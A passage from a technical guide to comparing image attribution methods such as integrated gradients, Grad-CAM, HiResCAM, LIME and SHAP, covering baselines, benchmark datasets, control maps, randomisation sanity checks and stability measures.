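- The valid image furthest from the real one in every pixel has no blind spot, but it contains a lot of information about the original, so it doesn't represent absence.
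- A blurred copy looks like a natural picture of missing detail, but it favours edges and texture, because smooth areas barely change when blurred.
- Random noise has no preferred colour, but some of its pixels will happen to match the image and score close to zero. Averaging over many noise images removes these artefacts.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a class score near zero, but they warn that this isn't enough. A tiny, carefully designed change to a picture of a microscope can bring its "elephant" score to zero, and a map made with that picture as the baseline would contain traces of the microscope.

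### What the variants change

Most variants of integrated gradients replace the baseline, the path or both. SmoothGrad is also a pixel-gradient method, but it has no baseline or path. Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, compared these methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The scores below are insertion minus deletion results for ResNet-50, so higher is better. The third column treats pixels with large negative attributions as important, while the last column counts only positive attributions.

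| Method | What it does differently | Ranked by size | Ranked by positive evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | uses only the gradient at the image | 0.021 | 0.004 |
| SmoothGrad | averages gradients over noisy copies of the image | 0.165 | 0.020 |
| Integrated gradients | follows a straight path from one baseline | 0.080 | 0.076 |
| Expected Gradients | averages over many baselines from the training data | 0.085 | 0.086 |
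| Guided IG | lets the gradients choose the path | 0.133 | 0.104 |
| Blur IG | sharpens a blurred copy step by step | 0.199 | 0.085 |
| Reveal-IG | narrows a cloud of random images around the real one | 0.196 | 0.234 |

SmoothGrad drops from third place to second-last when only positive evidence counts. The sign of its gradient shows whether brightening a pixel would raise the score, not whether the pixel supports the class. For example, a dark pixel that supports "killer whale" has a negative gradient. Anyone comparing these methods should therefore say whether they took absolute values, because that choice alone can change the ranking.

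SmoothGrad doesn't necessarily fix saturation either. In the four-region example, random noise pushes A's gradient above zero as often as below it, so the average stays at zero. Some versions average the absolute gradient instead, which gives a nonzero score that depends on the amount of noise. When the noise has a standard deviation of 0.15, A and B score 0.096 and C scores 0.1. At 0.2, A and B score 0.128 and overtake C. Sarpong and Commey also point out that the signed average is the exact gradient of a smoothed version of the model, while the absolute average isn't the gradient of any smoothed model.

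Like Gradient SHAP, Expected Gradients draws random training images as baselines and takes each gradient at a random point on the path. Averaging over baselines keeps pixels from getting zero attribution just because they match one baseline's colour, but *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) reports that the method often overestimates the importance of irrelevant background. This seems to happen because the baselines are real photographs, which differ from the image's background almost everywhere.

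Guided IG moves the least important pixels first. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2021) reports that this leaves less noise outside the object. The method keeps completeness but no longer guarantees equal credit for interchangeable inputs, because the path depends on the model. Sarpong and Commey describe the path as following the steepest gradients, the reverse of the original description.

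Reveal-IG is the newest of these methods. At each step it averages the model's score over random images, instead of using a single faded image as integrated gradients does. At first the random images centre on the average colour and vary as widely as pixels in the dataset do. By the end they centre on the real image, with a quarter of that spread.

Murphy and Shrestha designed Reveal-IG to reduce what they call shadows. In a test with two input features, they moved a bump in the model's output around a circle and recorded the attribution at one fixed point. The integrated gradients result changed sharply when the bump crossed the straight line from the baseline to that point, even though the bump was never near the point. Reveal-IG showed the same effect, but more weakly. On photographs, integrated gradients also accumulated most of its attribution early on the path, when the image still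 looked little like the final one.

Reveal-IG takes about 1.1 seconds per image on ResNet-50, compared with 0.165 seconds for integrated gradients with 50 steps. Its completeness applies to the average score over the noisy images, so its attributions don't add up exactly to the clean image's score. Its lead on positive evidence is large, and it also came first on both rankings for a vision transformer. Still, the results come from its inventors, and the test removed pixels by blurring them, which may have suited Blur IG.

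### Grad-CAM step by step

Grad-CAM is short for Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed it for convolutional networks, which slide small filters over the image. Each filter produces a channel, a grid of numbers (activations) that are high where the filter found its pattern. Late in the network, the patterns are things like ears or wheels, and the grid still roughly follows the layout of the image. The method has five steps:

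1. Run the image through the network and keep the activations $A^k$ of each channel $k$ in one layer, normally the last convolutional one.
2. Compute the gradient of the target class's logit $z_c$ with respect to every activation.
3. Average each channel's gradient over all $Z$ grid locations to get one weight per channel:

$$w_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

4. Add up the channels, each multiplied by its weight, and set negative results to zero (an operation called ReLU):

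$$L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_k w_k A^k\Bigr)$$

5. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image by interpolation, and usually rescale it to run from 0 to 1.

For a 224-by-224 image, the last layer of a ResNet has a 7-by-7 grid, so the map contains 49 numbers, each representing a 32-by-32-pixel square. The smooth transitions in the final picture come from interpolation, not from the network.

Selvaraju and colleagues included the ReLU to keep only the features that support the target class. Without it, the maps sometimes marked other objects and located the target less well. However, the ReLU also prevents the map from showing evidence against a class. Step 5 rescales every map that isn't blank so that its highest value is 1, which removes information about how strong the evidence was. Readers therefore can't compare the brightness of two Grad-CAM maps. The values also don't add up to the score.

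### The averaging failure and HiResCAM

Step 3 assumes that a channel matters equally everywhere in the image. Suppose a layer has one channel with two locations, left and right, whose activations are 2 and 1. The gradients are +1 and −1, so the pattern counts as evidence for the class on the left and against it on the right. The average gradient is zero, so the channel gets zero weight and the map is blank.

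Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, responded with a method that skips the averaging. HiResCAM multiplies each activation by its own gradient, location by location, and then adds up the channels. In the example it gives 2 and −1. With other gradients for the same activations, the two methods compare as follows:

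| Gradients | Channel weight | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1, −1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 2, −1 |
| +1, 0 | 0.5 | 1, 0.5 | 2, 0 |
| +0.5, +0.5 | 0.5 | 1, 0.5 | 1, 0.5 |

The middle row is arguably worse than the blank map, because a blank map at least looks like a failure. In the middle row, the right-hand location has no effect on the score, but Grad-CAM gives it half as much credit as the left-hand one. The resulting map is also identical to the one in the last row, where the right-hand location does affect the score.

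Draelos and Carin proved that HiResCAM is exact for networks in which a single fully connected layer follows the last convolutional layer. The logit is then the sum of every activation times its weight, plus a constant. Each activation's gradient is its weight, so the HiResCAM values are the products that the network adds up. In the first row of the table, they total 1, which is this channel's contribution to the logit.

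The averaging failure doesn't affect many common networks, including ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet. These average each channel over the grid before the final layer, so the gradient is the same at every location, as in the last row of the table. Draelos and Carin show that Grad-CAM and HiResCAM then give identical maps at the last convolutional layer. The failure can affect VGG-16, which ends in several fully connected layers. Switching to HiResCAM changes the map for VGG-16, but the proof for HiResCAM doesn't cover this network, so the new map isn't guaranteed to be better.

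Draelos and Carin had to remove the averaging from a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121 to compare Grad-CAM with HiResCAM. They report that the distance between the map and the locations the model used was always zero for HiResCAM and never zero for Grad-CAM. They computed those locations with the HiResCAM formula, so this result follows from the proof and isn't independent evidence.

Their test with people is more informative. They showed 250 pairs of maps to 42 online workers, who mostly judged the Grad-CAM maps to be bigger, rounder and more focused on the object. Grad-CAM's maps looked more convincing than HiResCAM's, even though they are less exact. For sofas, the workers chose Grad-CAM as more focused in 80% of answers and HiResCAM in 13%. On the ResNet, Grad-CAM's maps also overlapped slightly better with the outlined objects (31.8% against 29.1%).

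A map that spreads too far can also mislead. Draelos and Carin show Grad-CAM maps of chest CT scans that mark the heart and body wall for two lung abnormalities. HiResCAM, applied to the same model and scans, marked the lungs.

The proof is limited to cells in the last grid. In both methods, each cell's activation depends on a much larger part of the image than the square it covers on the map. HiResCAM can show that the top-left cell raised the score by 2, but not which pixels activated it.

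### Saturation and noise in the channel weights

Grad-CAM's weights come from gradients, so saturation can affect them too. *CF-CAM* (He, Pan and Yao, 2025) describes two problems identified in earlier work: saturated channels get too little weight, and a local spike in the gradient can give an irrelevant channel too much.

Saturation is a bigger problem in some networks than in others. In a ResNet, the logit's gradient at the last convolutional layer can't saturate, because it consists of fixed weights from training and doesn't depend on the image. Saturation becomes a concern in earlier layers, in networks with several layers after the convolutions, and for maps that explain a probability.

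Some variants don't use gradients. Ablation-CAM switches off one channel at a time and records the fall in the class score. Score-CAM uses each channel as a mask on the image and measures the effect on the model's confidence. Both need a pass through the network for every channel. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 channels, so this takes about as much computation as Kernel SHAP. Eigen-CAM takes little computation, but it only extracts the dominant pattern in the activations. Because it doesn't use the class score, it gives the same map for "tiger cat" and "boxer" and doesn't explain either prediction.

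### Choosing a layer, and adapting Grad-CAM to vision transformers

Grad-CAM works on any convolutional layer, but the map depends heavily on which one is used. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) describes the trade-off. Deep layers respond to objects and their parts, but their grids are only 7 by 7 or 14 by 14. Shallow layers have grids as fine as 56 by 56, but they respond to edges and textures, and their maps are noisier and less specific to the class. Selvaraju and colleagues also found that Grad-CAM was worse at telling classes apart at shallower layers of a ResNet.

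Averaging the gradient also fails in shallow layers, even in a ResNet, because the gradient there differs from one location to the next. Domeniconi and colleagues propose RefineCAM, which multiplies maps from shallow layers by maps from deeper ones. The deeper maps suppress noise away from the object, and the shallow maps add detail.

Grad-CAM needs an extra step for vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and represent each patch as a token, or list of numbers. Attention layers then let the tokens exchange information. With a 224-by-224 image, the common model ViT-B/16 has 196 patch tokens of 768 numbers each, plus one class token that collects information from the others and usually feeds the final classifier. To apply Grad-CAM, software sets the class token aside, arranges the patch tokens in a 14-by-14 grid, and treats the 768 numbers as channels. The rest of the procedure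 stays the same.

In a vision transformer that classifies from a class token, Grad-CAM produces an all-zero map if it uses activations from after the last attention layer. The patch tokens can no longer influence the class token at that point, so their gradient is zero. Users have to take the activations that enter the last attention layer, or earlier ones. Swin transformers don't have this problem, because they have no class token and average all their patch tokens at the end, much as a ResNet does.

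Even with the right layer, a token indicates location less reliably than a cell in a convolutional grid. Attention can move information across the whole image in one step, so by the last layer the top-left token may carry evidence from the bottom right. Grad-CAM can fail completely on models with linear attention, which requires less computation than standard attention.

### How the maps look and where they fail

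An integrated gradients map usually looks like a scatter of bright dots, denser on the object but present nearly everywhere. Neighbouring pixels can have very different gradients, and with a black baseline the method also multiplies each gradient by the pixel's brightness. Plotting hides some of this variation. Sturmfels and colleagues, for example, add up the colour channels, take the absolute value and cap the brightest 1% of pixels.

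The fine detail can be useful. On a photograph of a retina, Sundararajan and colleagues found positive values around the edges of lesions and negative values inside them, which suggested that the network relied on the boundaries. A 7-by-7 grid is too coarse to show this. To compare the values with LIME or SHAP, it makes sense to add them up within each region. Because of completeness, the regional sums still add up to the difference in score.

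In *AGOP as Explanation*, Katakam (2026) tested both methods on 8-by-8-pixel images containing a known four-pixel shape. When the shape appeared at random positions, the highest-scored pixel fell on it in 97% of images for integrated gradients and in 14% for Grad-CAM. When the shape multiplied the brightness of a random background, integrated gradients did worse than random scores, with an overlap of 0.048 against 0.060. In that case, the gradient at the shape's pixels depended on the random background, so the method mostly recorded noise. The network had only 234 parameters, so these figures show that both outcomes are possible, but not how often they occur in practice.

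A Grad-CAM map usually consists of one or two smooth blobs. It can't separate small objects that lie close together or trace an outline, and it fails badly when the grid is too coarse. In a second test, Katakam used a ResNet-18 on computer-generated scenes. The network's last grid was only 2 by 2, and the highest-scored pixel was on an object in 0.2% of images, although objects covered 16% of the picture. Interpolation is probably the cause, because enlarging a 2-by-2 grid always places the peak near a corner, where these scenes probably had few objects. A ResNet-18 shrinks its input 32-fold, so the images must have been about 64 pixels wide. With 224-pixel images, the same network has a 7-by-7 grid.

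## Choosing models, images and controls

In Katakam's small-scale test, integrated gradients found the shape in 97% of images under one design and did worse than random scores under another. People who design a test can therefore determine its result without meaning to. The best protection is to make the choices below before looking at any maps.

### Models

A ranking of methods on one network may not hold on another. The table gives ARCC scores that Domeniconi and colleagues measured on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. ARCC is a composite score that gives higher values to maps that put the pixels in a useful order, cover little of the image, and change little when the method runs again on the masked image.

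| Network | LIME | Kernel SHAP | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| ResNet18 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| Swin-Tiny | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

Integrated gradients clearly leads on VGG11 and ResNet18, two older convolutional networks. LIME leads on Swin-Tiny, a transformer, and ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer convolutional design, but it would have ranked last in a test on ResNet18 alone.

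Adding networks helps only if they differ. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) compared eight methods on six architectures and four datasets. The methods' rankings could diverge between settings but were very consistent across checkpoints (saved stages) of the same training run, so testing five checkpoints of one ResNet is closer to testing one model than five. It's better to use architectures that differ in ways that affect the maps, such as a ResNet, VGG-16 and a vision transformer.

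### Photographs with outlines

Collections such as ImageNet-S provide photographs with the object outlined, but the model may have used something outside the outline. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) cites earlier work in which classifiers missed a cow on a beach and labelled an empty green hillside "herd of sheep". A faithful map of the second prediction would mark the grass. Photographers also tend to centre their subject, so a map that always marks the middle of the picture scores well against the outlines.

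Photographs are still necessary because most classifiers are built for them. Removal tests can use photographs without assuming that the object's outline is the correct explanation.

### Synthetic images

With synthetic images, the designer decides which features can predict the class. Domeniconi and colleagues drew filled or empty circles, squares and triangles on crowded pages from *Where's Waldo?*, varying the shapes' colour, size, rotation and position at random. All six classes share the same pool of backgrounds, so the background can't help predict the class, and a map that highlights the background is wrong. The networks reached about 99% accuracy on backgrounds that weren't in the training set. Domeniconi and colleagues used these images to compare metrics, not to rank attribution methods.

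The design leaves open which part of a shape the network uses. Three corners may be enough to recognise a triangle, and a faithful map would then mark only the corners and lose points for missing the rest. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on images in which objects at the centre and at the edge both determined the label, and it reached 100% accuracy on its training data using only the objects at the edge. A map may therefore be correct even if it misses part of the intended evidence, but not if it marks an uninformative background.

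CLEVR-XAI, a dataset by Arras and colleagues, has 10,000 computer-generated scenes with 3 to 10 objects each. The network gets a scene and a question, such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", and chooses one of 28 answers. In 39,761 of the questions, only one object matters. The main score, mass accuracy, is the share of a map's total relevance that falls on that object.

Integrated gradients scored 0.71 with a baseline of the average colour and 0.27 with a black one. Grad-CAM was one of the two worst of the ten methods, which didn't include LIME or SHAP. Neither result transfers directly to photographs:

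- The average colour is a grey close to that of the floor. The factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ is then small on the floor whatever the network does there, which probably flatters integrated gradients. Few photographs have a single background colour that would help in the same way.
- The network has many layers after its last convolution, so a channel's gradient can differ between locations. Arras and colleagues blame Grad-CAM's averaging step for its poor result. An ordinary ResNet avoids this problem at its last layer.

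*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) lets researchers remove evidence without creating an unfamiliar image. Its 50 artificial bird species differ in five parts: beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. The software can redraw any bird without its beak, for example, and the training set already includes birds with missing parts. To test a map, Hesse and colleagues remove one part at a time, record how much the class's logit falls, and check whether the map ranks the parts in the same order.

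Integrated gradients did best on average across three networks, among the methods that work with any of them. LIME found the important parts about as well but was poor at showing how important each one was. Grad-CAM tended to miss parts, perhaps because the parts are small. The comparison didn't include SHAP. Some methods ranked differently from one network to another here too.

All the methods ranked the parts poorly, but this may be partly due to errors in the reference ranking. In the four-region example, removing A alone or B alone changes nothing, so this test would score both as unimportant. The same can happen when any of several combinations of parts is enough to identify a bird. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that the test assumes the model processes each part separately.

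### Controlled models

Researchers can avoid doubt about what a model learned in training by controlling the model as well as the images. In AttributionLab, Zhang and colleagues set the network's weights by hand so that it counts the pixels of certain colours and predicts whichever of those colours is most common. Every pixel of a counted colour matters equally. After the softmax, pixels of the target colour raise its probability and pixels of the other counted colours lower it, so the correct sign of each counted pixel's attribution is also known.

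The score combines how much of the map falls on relevant pixels with how many of those pixels it finds. Zhang and colleagues set the pass mark at 0.5:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| LIME | passes with regions from quickshift or SAM, fails with regions from Felzenszwalb's algorithm |
| Deep SHAP | passes if signs are ignored, fails on positive or negative evidence alone |
| Grad-CAM | passes on positive evidence, compared with a smoothed answer |
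| Integrated gradients | passes with the exact background colour as baseline, fails with black |

The background was nearly black, at 20 out of 255 in each colour channel, so a small error in the baseline was enough to make integrated gradients fail. The influence of segmentation and baseline is probably the finding that best transfers to other settings, since Hasić's experiments and CLEVR-XAI also support it. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because a hand-built colour counter is much simpler than most trained networks.

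Zhang and colleagues also built a version that reacts unpredictably to unfamiliar colours, as a trained network might. For this version, the ranking of methods by insertion score had a correlation of 0.02 with the ranking from the known answer, compared with 0.42 for the version without this behaviour. This is a good reason to run at least one test with a known answer alongside insertion and deletion.

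Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, restricted which inputs could reach the output of trained networks. Their DiFull test puts four photographs in a two-by-two grid and gives each its own classification head, with no connection to the other three photographs. The top-left and bottom-right photographs show the same class, say a cat. Only the top-left cat can affect the top-left score, so any credit an explanation of that score gives the bottom-right cat is an error. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, point out that this is stricter than blanking out the other photographs, because a blank patch can still influence the network through its shape and position.

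Grad-CAM marked both cats because it gives each channel a single weight, so a channel that responds to cats lights up in both places. If the two cats get equal attribution, only half of the map's total is in the right cell. Integrated gradients was nearly perfect, but it could hardly have failed, because the gradient of a disconnected pixel is always zero. A plain gradient map passes for the same reason, even though saturation makes it a poor measure of contribution. DiFull can therefore identify a method that fails, but it can't rank the methods that pass.

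Grad-CAM's failure matters for networks such as VGG-16, where gradients differ between locations. In an ordinary ResNet, both cats contribute to the score, so Grad-CAM correctly marks both. Rao and colleagues didn't test LIME or SHAP. Exact Shapley values would pass the test because a disconnected region never changes the score, but estimates from random samples might not.

### The target class and the predictions to keep

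The choice between explaining the predicted class and the true class matters only when the classifier is wrong. If it labels a boxer "tiger cat", the map for "tiger cat" shows what led to the mistake, while the map for "boxer" shows what evidence the model found for the true class. The predicted class is the better default for testing faithfulness, because it explains the decision the model made. If the model used a sofa in the image, comparing the predicted-class map with the dog's outline would penalise a method for correctly showing this.

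Many studies keep only correct or confident predictions. Arras and colleagues dropped wrong answers to reduce noise, and Rao and colleagues required a confidence of at least 0.99 so that each photograph would contain clear evidence. Such filters raise the scores. In CLEVR-XAI, the score for integrated gradients rose from 0.71 to 0.75 on predictions with a probability above 0.99999, and to 0.80 when the target object was large.

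A confidence filter can also favour some methods over others. Probabilities saturate when the model is confident, so if the maps explain probabilities, the filter keeps the images on which Grad-CAM's gradients are weakest. Explaining logits avoids this problem. It's better still to keep every prediction and report right and wrong ones separately, since people often want an explanation because the model made a mistake.

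Discarding failed maps has a similar effect. Arras and colleagues left out images for which Grad-CAM returned only zeros. A method that often returns blank maps would then be scored only on the images where it produces something, so a blank map should count as a failure.

### Signs, scaling and resolution

Suppose a photograph shows a cat and a dog on a sofa, and the target is "tiger cat". The second column holds the contributions from a method that keeps signs. The other columns show common ways of turning them into a map with a maximum of 1:

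| Region | Signed | Absolute values | Negatives set to zero | Stretched from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | +0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sofa | +0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.56 |
| Wall | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Dog | −0.4 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

Taking absolute values makes the dog look like the second-best evidence for "tiger cat", although it lowers that score. A test that removes regions in this order would remove the dog second, which would raise the score, and the test would penalize the method for an error that the user introduced. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, note that removal metrics usually rank features by size and ignore the sign. In FunnyBirds, taking absolute values of integrated gradients made the maps slightly more complete but worse at distinguishing classes.

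Absolute values are appropriate for showing what affected the score in either direction. If the comparison includes Grad-CAM, setting negative values to zero for every method is fairer, because Grad-CAM already does this.

Integrated gradients also gives each pixel three values, one per colour channel. If they are +0.3, −0.3 and 0, their sum is 0, but the sum of their squares is 0.18. Only the plain sum preserves completeness. Arras and colleagues tried ten ways of combining the channels and reported the best for each method. For mass accuracy, the best ones squared the values, which concentrates a map on its peaks. If two pixels score 0.5 and 0.1, the first has 83% of the total before squaring and 96% after. The 0.71 for integrated gradients is therefore a best case, because the way of combining channels was chosen after scoring the options against the correct answers.

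Rescaling the map to run from 0 to 1 keeps the regions in the same order but gives the wall a value of 0.44, even though the wall contributed nothing. Whether this matters depends on the metric. Domeniconi and colleagues raised every value of one map to the power 1/8, which changes the values but not their order. The map's score on ROAD, a removal test that uses only the order, stayed at 0.71, while its ARCC score fell from 0.83 to 0.63.

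The cut-off is another arbitrary choice. *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2025) cites work on medical image segmentation in which the cut-off greatly changed how good the results looked. In the table above, a cut-off of 0.5 selects the cat and the sofa from the stretched map, but only the cat from the map with negatives set to zero.

The resolution of the maps also affects the comparison. On photograph grids without the disconnection, Rao and colleagues found that pixel-level integrated gradients put positive values almost as often outside the right photograph as inside it. When they applied the method to the last convolutional layer, it located the photograph about as well as Grad-CAM. Heavily blurring the pixel-level map also worked, and on VGG11 the blurred map located the photograph better than Grad-CAM did. Much of Grad-CAM's apparent advantage in locating objects may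 therefore come from its smooth map and from explaining only the end of the network. Summing each method's map over the same regions removes most of the difference in smoothness.

### Number of images and seeds

Scores vary widely between images. ARCC had a standard deviation of 0.27 for integrated gradients on ResNet18, so the 95% margin of error on the average over $n$ images is about $1.96 \times 0.27/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.053 for 100 images and 0.017 for 1,000.

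Comparisons should use the difference between two methods' scores on each image, because both methods are tested on the same easy and hard images. If those differences have a standard deviation of 0.3, estimating their mean to within 0.03 with 95% confidence takes about 384 images. Hesse and colleagues found that 500 test images gave stable results on FunnyBirds.

LIME and Kernel SHAP also need several random seeds. Each image's scores should be averaged across seeds before further analysis, since five runs on 500 images still cover only 500 images. Training seeds matter too, because networks trained from different seeds can be equally accurate but rely on different evidence. Retraining takes a lot of compute for ImageNet networks but little for small ones trained on synthetic shapes.

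### Control maps

A control map shows what score a method could get without using the model. Domeniconi and colleagues made one that sets every pixel to 0.5, except one at 0 and one at 1. They scored it with Average Drop, which multiplies the image by the map and records how much the class probability falls. This control only dims the image, and it did about as well as real attribution methods.

The control map also got a misleadingly high score on ADCC, the harmonic mean of three scores. It covers half of the image on average, so it scores 0.5 for compactness, and it stays the same when recomputed, so it scores 1 for consistency. If dimming doesn't lower the probability, the third score is also 1, and ADCC is $3/(1/0.5 + 1/1 + 1/1) = 0.75$. The map scored low on both ROAD and ARCC.

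Every comparison needs at least these four controls:

| Control map | How to make it | What it means if a method does no better |
|---|---|---|
| Random | draw a random score for each region | the method's ordering adds nothing on this test |
| Central blob | lower the score with distance from the centre | the test may mainly reward centred objects |
| Edge filter | score each pixel by the local change in brightness | the map may be tracing the picture |
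| Constant | give every pixel 0.5, except one at 0 and one at 1 | the metric may not measure location at all |

The random map should have the same resolution as the method's map, because removing scattered pixels affects a network differently from removing solid blocks. For metrics that depend on the size of the scores, the first three controls should also use the method's own values, with the highest value going to the control's top region, the next highest to its second, and so on.

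### A minimal design

The following design compares LIME, Kernel SHAP, Grad-CAM and integrated gradients on photographs and on images with a partly known answer:

1. **Networks.** Use ResNet-50, VGG-16 and ViT-B/16, with one version of each trained on ImageNet and one on FunnyBirds.
2. **Images.** Draw 500 ImageNet validation photographs at random, each from a different class, and add the 500 FunnyBirds test images. Set aside another 50 photographs for choosing settings.
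3. **Target.** Explain the logit of the predicted class. Keep wrong predictions and report them separately. A network with 76% accuracy would provide about 120 among the photographs.
4. **Maps.** Give LIME and Kernel SHAP the same regions (about 50), the same blurred fill and 1,000 trials each, and switch off Kernel SHAP's default limit of 10 features. Run integrated gradients with 50 steps from the same blurred image. Take Grad-CAM from the last convolutional layer, or from the activations that enter the last attention layer of the transformer.
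5. **Common form.** Add up the signed values within each region, or within each bird part for FunnyBirds. Set negative totals to zero and divide by the sum. Count blank maps as failures. Keep the signed totals for a separate comparison without Grad-CAM.
6. **Seeds and controls.** Use five seeds for LIME, Kernel SHAP and the random map, and average the scores for each image. Run all four controls through every test.
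7. **Comparison.** On FunnyBirds, correlate the map's ranking of the parts with the fall in the logit when each part is removed. On photographs, use removal tests. Calculate the difference between two methods on each image, then resample the images 1,000 times to get a 95% interval. Report each network separately, and claim a general winner only if the interval lies on the same side of zero for all three.

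LIME and Kernel SHAP take up most of the computing time. With 1,000 images, three networks, two methods, five seeds and 1,000 trials, they need 30 million passes, or a little over eight hours at 1,000 images a second. Repeating everything with a second fill would double that.

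## Checking that a map depends on the model and holds steady

Before that scoring starts, it helps to check that a method's maps change when the model changes and stay much the same when the image changes in ways that don't matter to the model. Both checks need only a few dozen images. A method that clearly fails either one probably isn't worth putting through removal tests, which take much more computation.

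### Randomising the weights or the labels

If a map explains a trained network, destroying what the network learned should change the map. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) turns this idea into a test. Its simplest case is the linear model $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, whose gradient is $(w_1, w_2)$, so new weights give a new gradient map, as the test requires.

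For deep networks, they replaced the trained weights with random ones in three ways:

- all layers at once
- in a cascade that starts at the output layer and works back towards the input, with a new map after each step
- one layer at a time, while the other layers keep their trained weights

A companion test trains the same architecture on shuffled labels. Because these labels are unrelated to the images, the network can only memorise its training set. If its maps still look like those of a network trained on the correct labels, the maps don't reflect the link between images and labels. This test takes more compute because it requires a second training run.

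*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, lists three measures that Adebayo and colleagues used to compare two maps: rank correlation, the correlation between histograms of the maps' edge directions, and structural similarity (SSIM), which compares local brightness, contrast and pattern.

The best-known method to fail was guided backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative values as it works back through the network. Its pictures are unusually sharp but hardly depended on the trained weights or the labels. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies those pictures by a Grad-CAM map, also failed, while Grad-CAM itself passed. Integrated gradients gave mixed results. The object's outline stayed visible after Adebayo and colleagues randomized the weights in several blocks of layers. The rank correlation with the original map stayed high when they took absolute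 values, but fell to about zero almost immediately when they kept the signs.

### Why the verdict depends on the set-up

A small calculation shows how absolute values can produce that split. For a linear classifier, integrated gradients with a black baseline gives pixel $i$ the value $w_i x_i$. If half of an image's pixels are black and half are white, and two classifiers have independent random weights, the expected rank correlation between their maps is 0 when signs are kept. With absolute values, every black pixel scores 0 in both maps and ranks below every white one, so the image alone raises the correlation to 0.86.

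The similarity measure also affects the test result. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) ran the cascade on a vision transformer called HiT and found more similarity with Pearson correlation than with rank correlation. The test has no agreed cut-off, so a borderline method can pass under one measure and fail under another.

Convolution filters with random weights still respond to edges, and their activations follow the layout of the image. In a photograph of one object against a plain wall, most of the contrast is on the object, so faithful maps of the random and trained networks may both mark it. The maps would then look alike even if the method had no fault.

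*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) removes this confusion by changing the task. It uses images that contain both a digit and a shape, and compares a network trained to name the digit, one trained to name the shape, and a random one. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the object that determined the label, and their maps looked clearly different from the random network's. Guided backpropagation therefore passed, although it had failed in 2018. The paper concludes that this kind of check gives no reason to prefer plain gradients to guided backpropagation. That seems fair for these tasks, but the earlier failure still matters because it was on ordinary photographs, where most people would use the method.

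The order of randomisation also affects the result. In an ordinary ResNet, Grad-CAM takes its channel weights directly from the final layer. Randomising only that layer makes the map a random mixture of channels that still detect features such as ears and wheels, so the map may well stay on the object. Randomising the first layer instead scrambles the input to every later layer. Similarity scores from different orders, or from different stages of a cascade, therefore aren't comparable. Randomising all layers at once is simplest to report, while randomising them layer by layer helps show which layers a map depends on.

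### What a pass establishes

Passing a weight-randomization test shows that a map depends on the network's weights in some way, but the map may still mark the wrong regions. For example, a method could fill its maps with random scores, using the weights as the seed of the random number generator. New weights would give a completely different map, so the method would pass, even though its maps have nothing to do with the image.

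*Disentangling Visual Transformers* overlooks this when it takes low similarity after randomisation as a sign that the highlighted regions are the ones the model uses. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies both tests to networks that locate objects. It more carefully treats the tests as a check on whether a method suits a given kind of model and task.

The randomisation test may also fail to separate methods. In *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021), every method passed full randomisation on a simple network with synthetic images. LIME and Kernel SHAP should nearly always pass because they use only the model's scores, which change when the weights change.

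Very small contributions can be a useful warning sign, and rescaling can hide them. A network with random weights and 1,000 classes often gives each class a probability near 0.001 whatever the image shows, so the contributions in its maps are tiny. Stretching such a map to run from 0 to 1 makes it look as strong as one from a trained network, so it helps to record the total size of the contributions before rescaling.

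### Max-Sensitivity and unchanged predictions

The usual measure of stability is Max-Sensitivity, which Yeh and colleagues introduced in 2019. If $g(x)$ is the map for image $x$, it is the largest change in the map that any small change $e$ to the image can cause:

$$\max_{\|e\| \le r} \|g(x+e) - g(x)\|$$

The radius $r$ limits how much the image may change, and a lower score means a steadier map. Software can't try every change $e$ within that limit, so it draws a few at random and keeps the highest score. Nishankar and colleagues drew three per image. The highest of three scores is usually well below the true maximum, and more draws can raise the score but never lower it, so a comparison needs the same number of draws for every method. Random draws are also little help in judging how a map holds up against deliberate attacks. Sarpong and Commey cite work in which specially designed changes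 produced arbitrary maps while barely affecting the prediction.

If noise changes a prediction from "boxer" to "tiger cat", the map should change too, because the evidence for the new prediction is different. A stability test that includes pairs of original and noisy images like this partly measures how robust the classifier is.

A prediction can stay the same while the reasons for it change. If a sticker covers A in the four-region example, the score stays at 1.0, but A's Shapley value falls from 0.4 to 0 and B's rises from 0.4 to 0.8, so a faithful map has to change. Stability tests should therefore use changes that are unlikely to remove evidence, such as faint noise.

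### A benchmark that keeps only unchanged predictions

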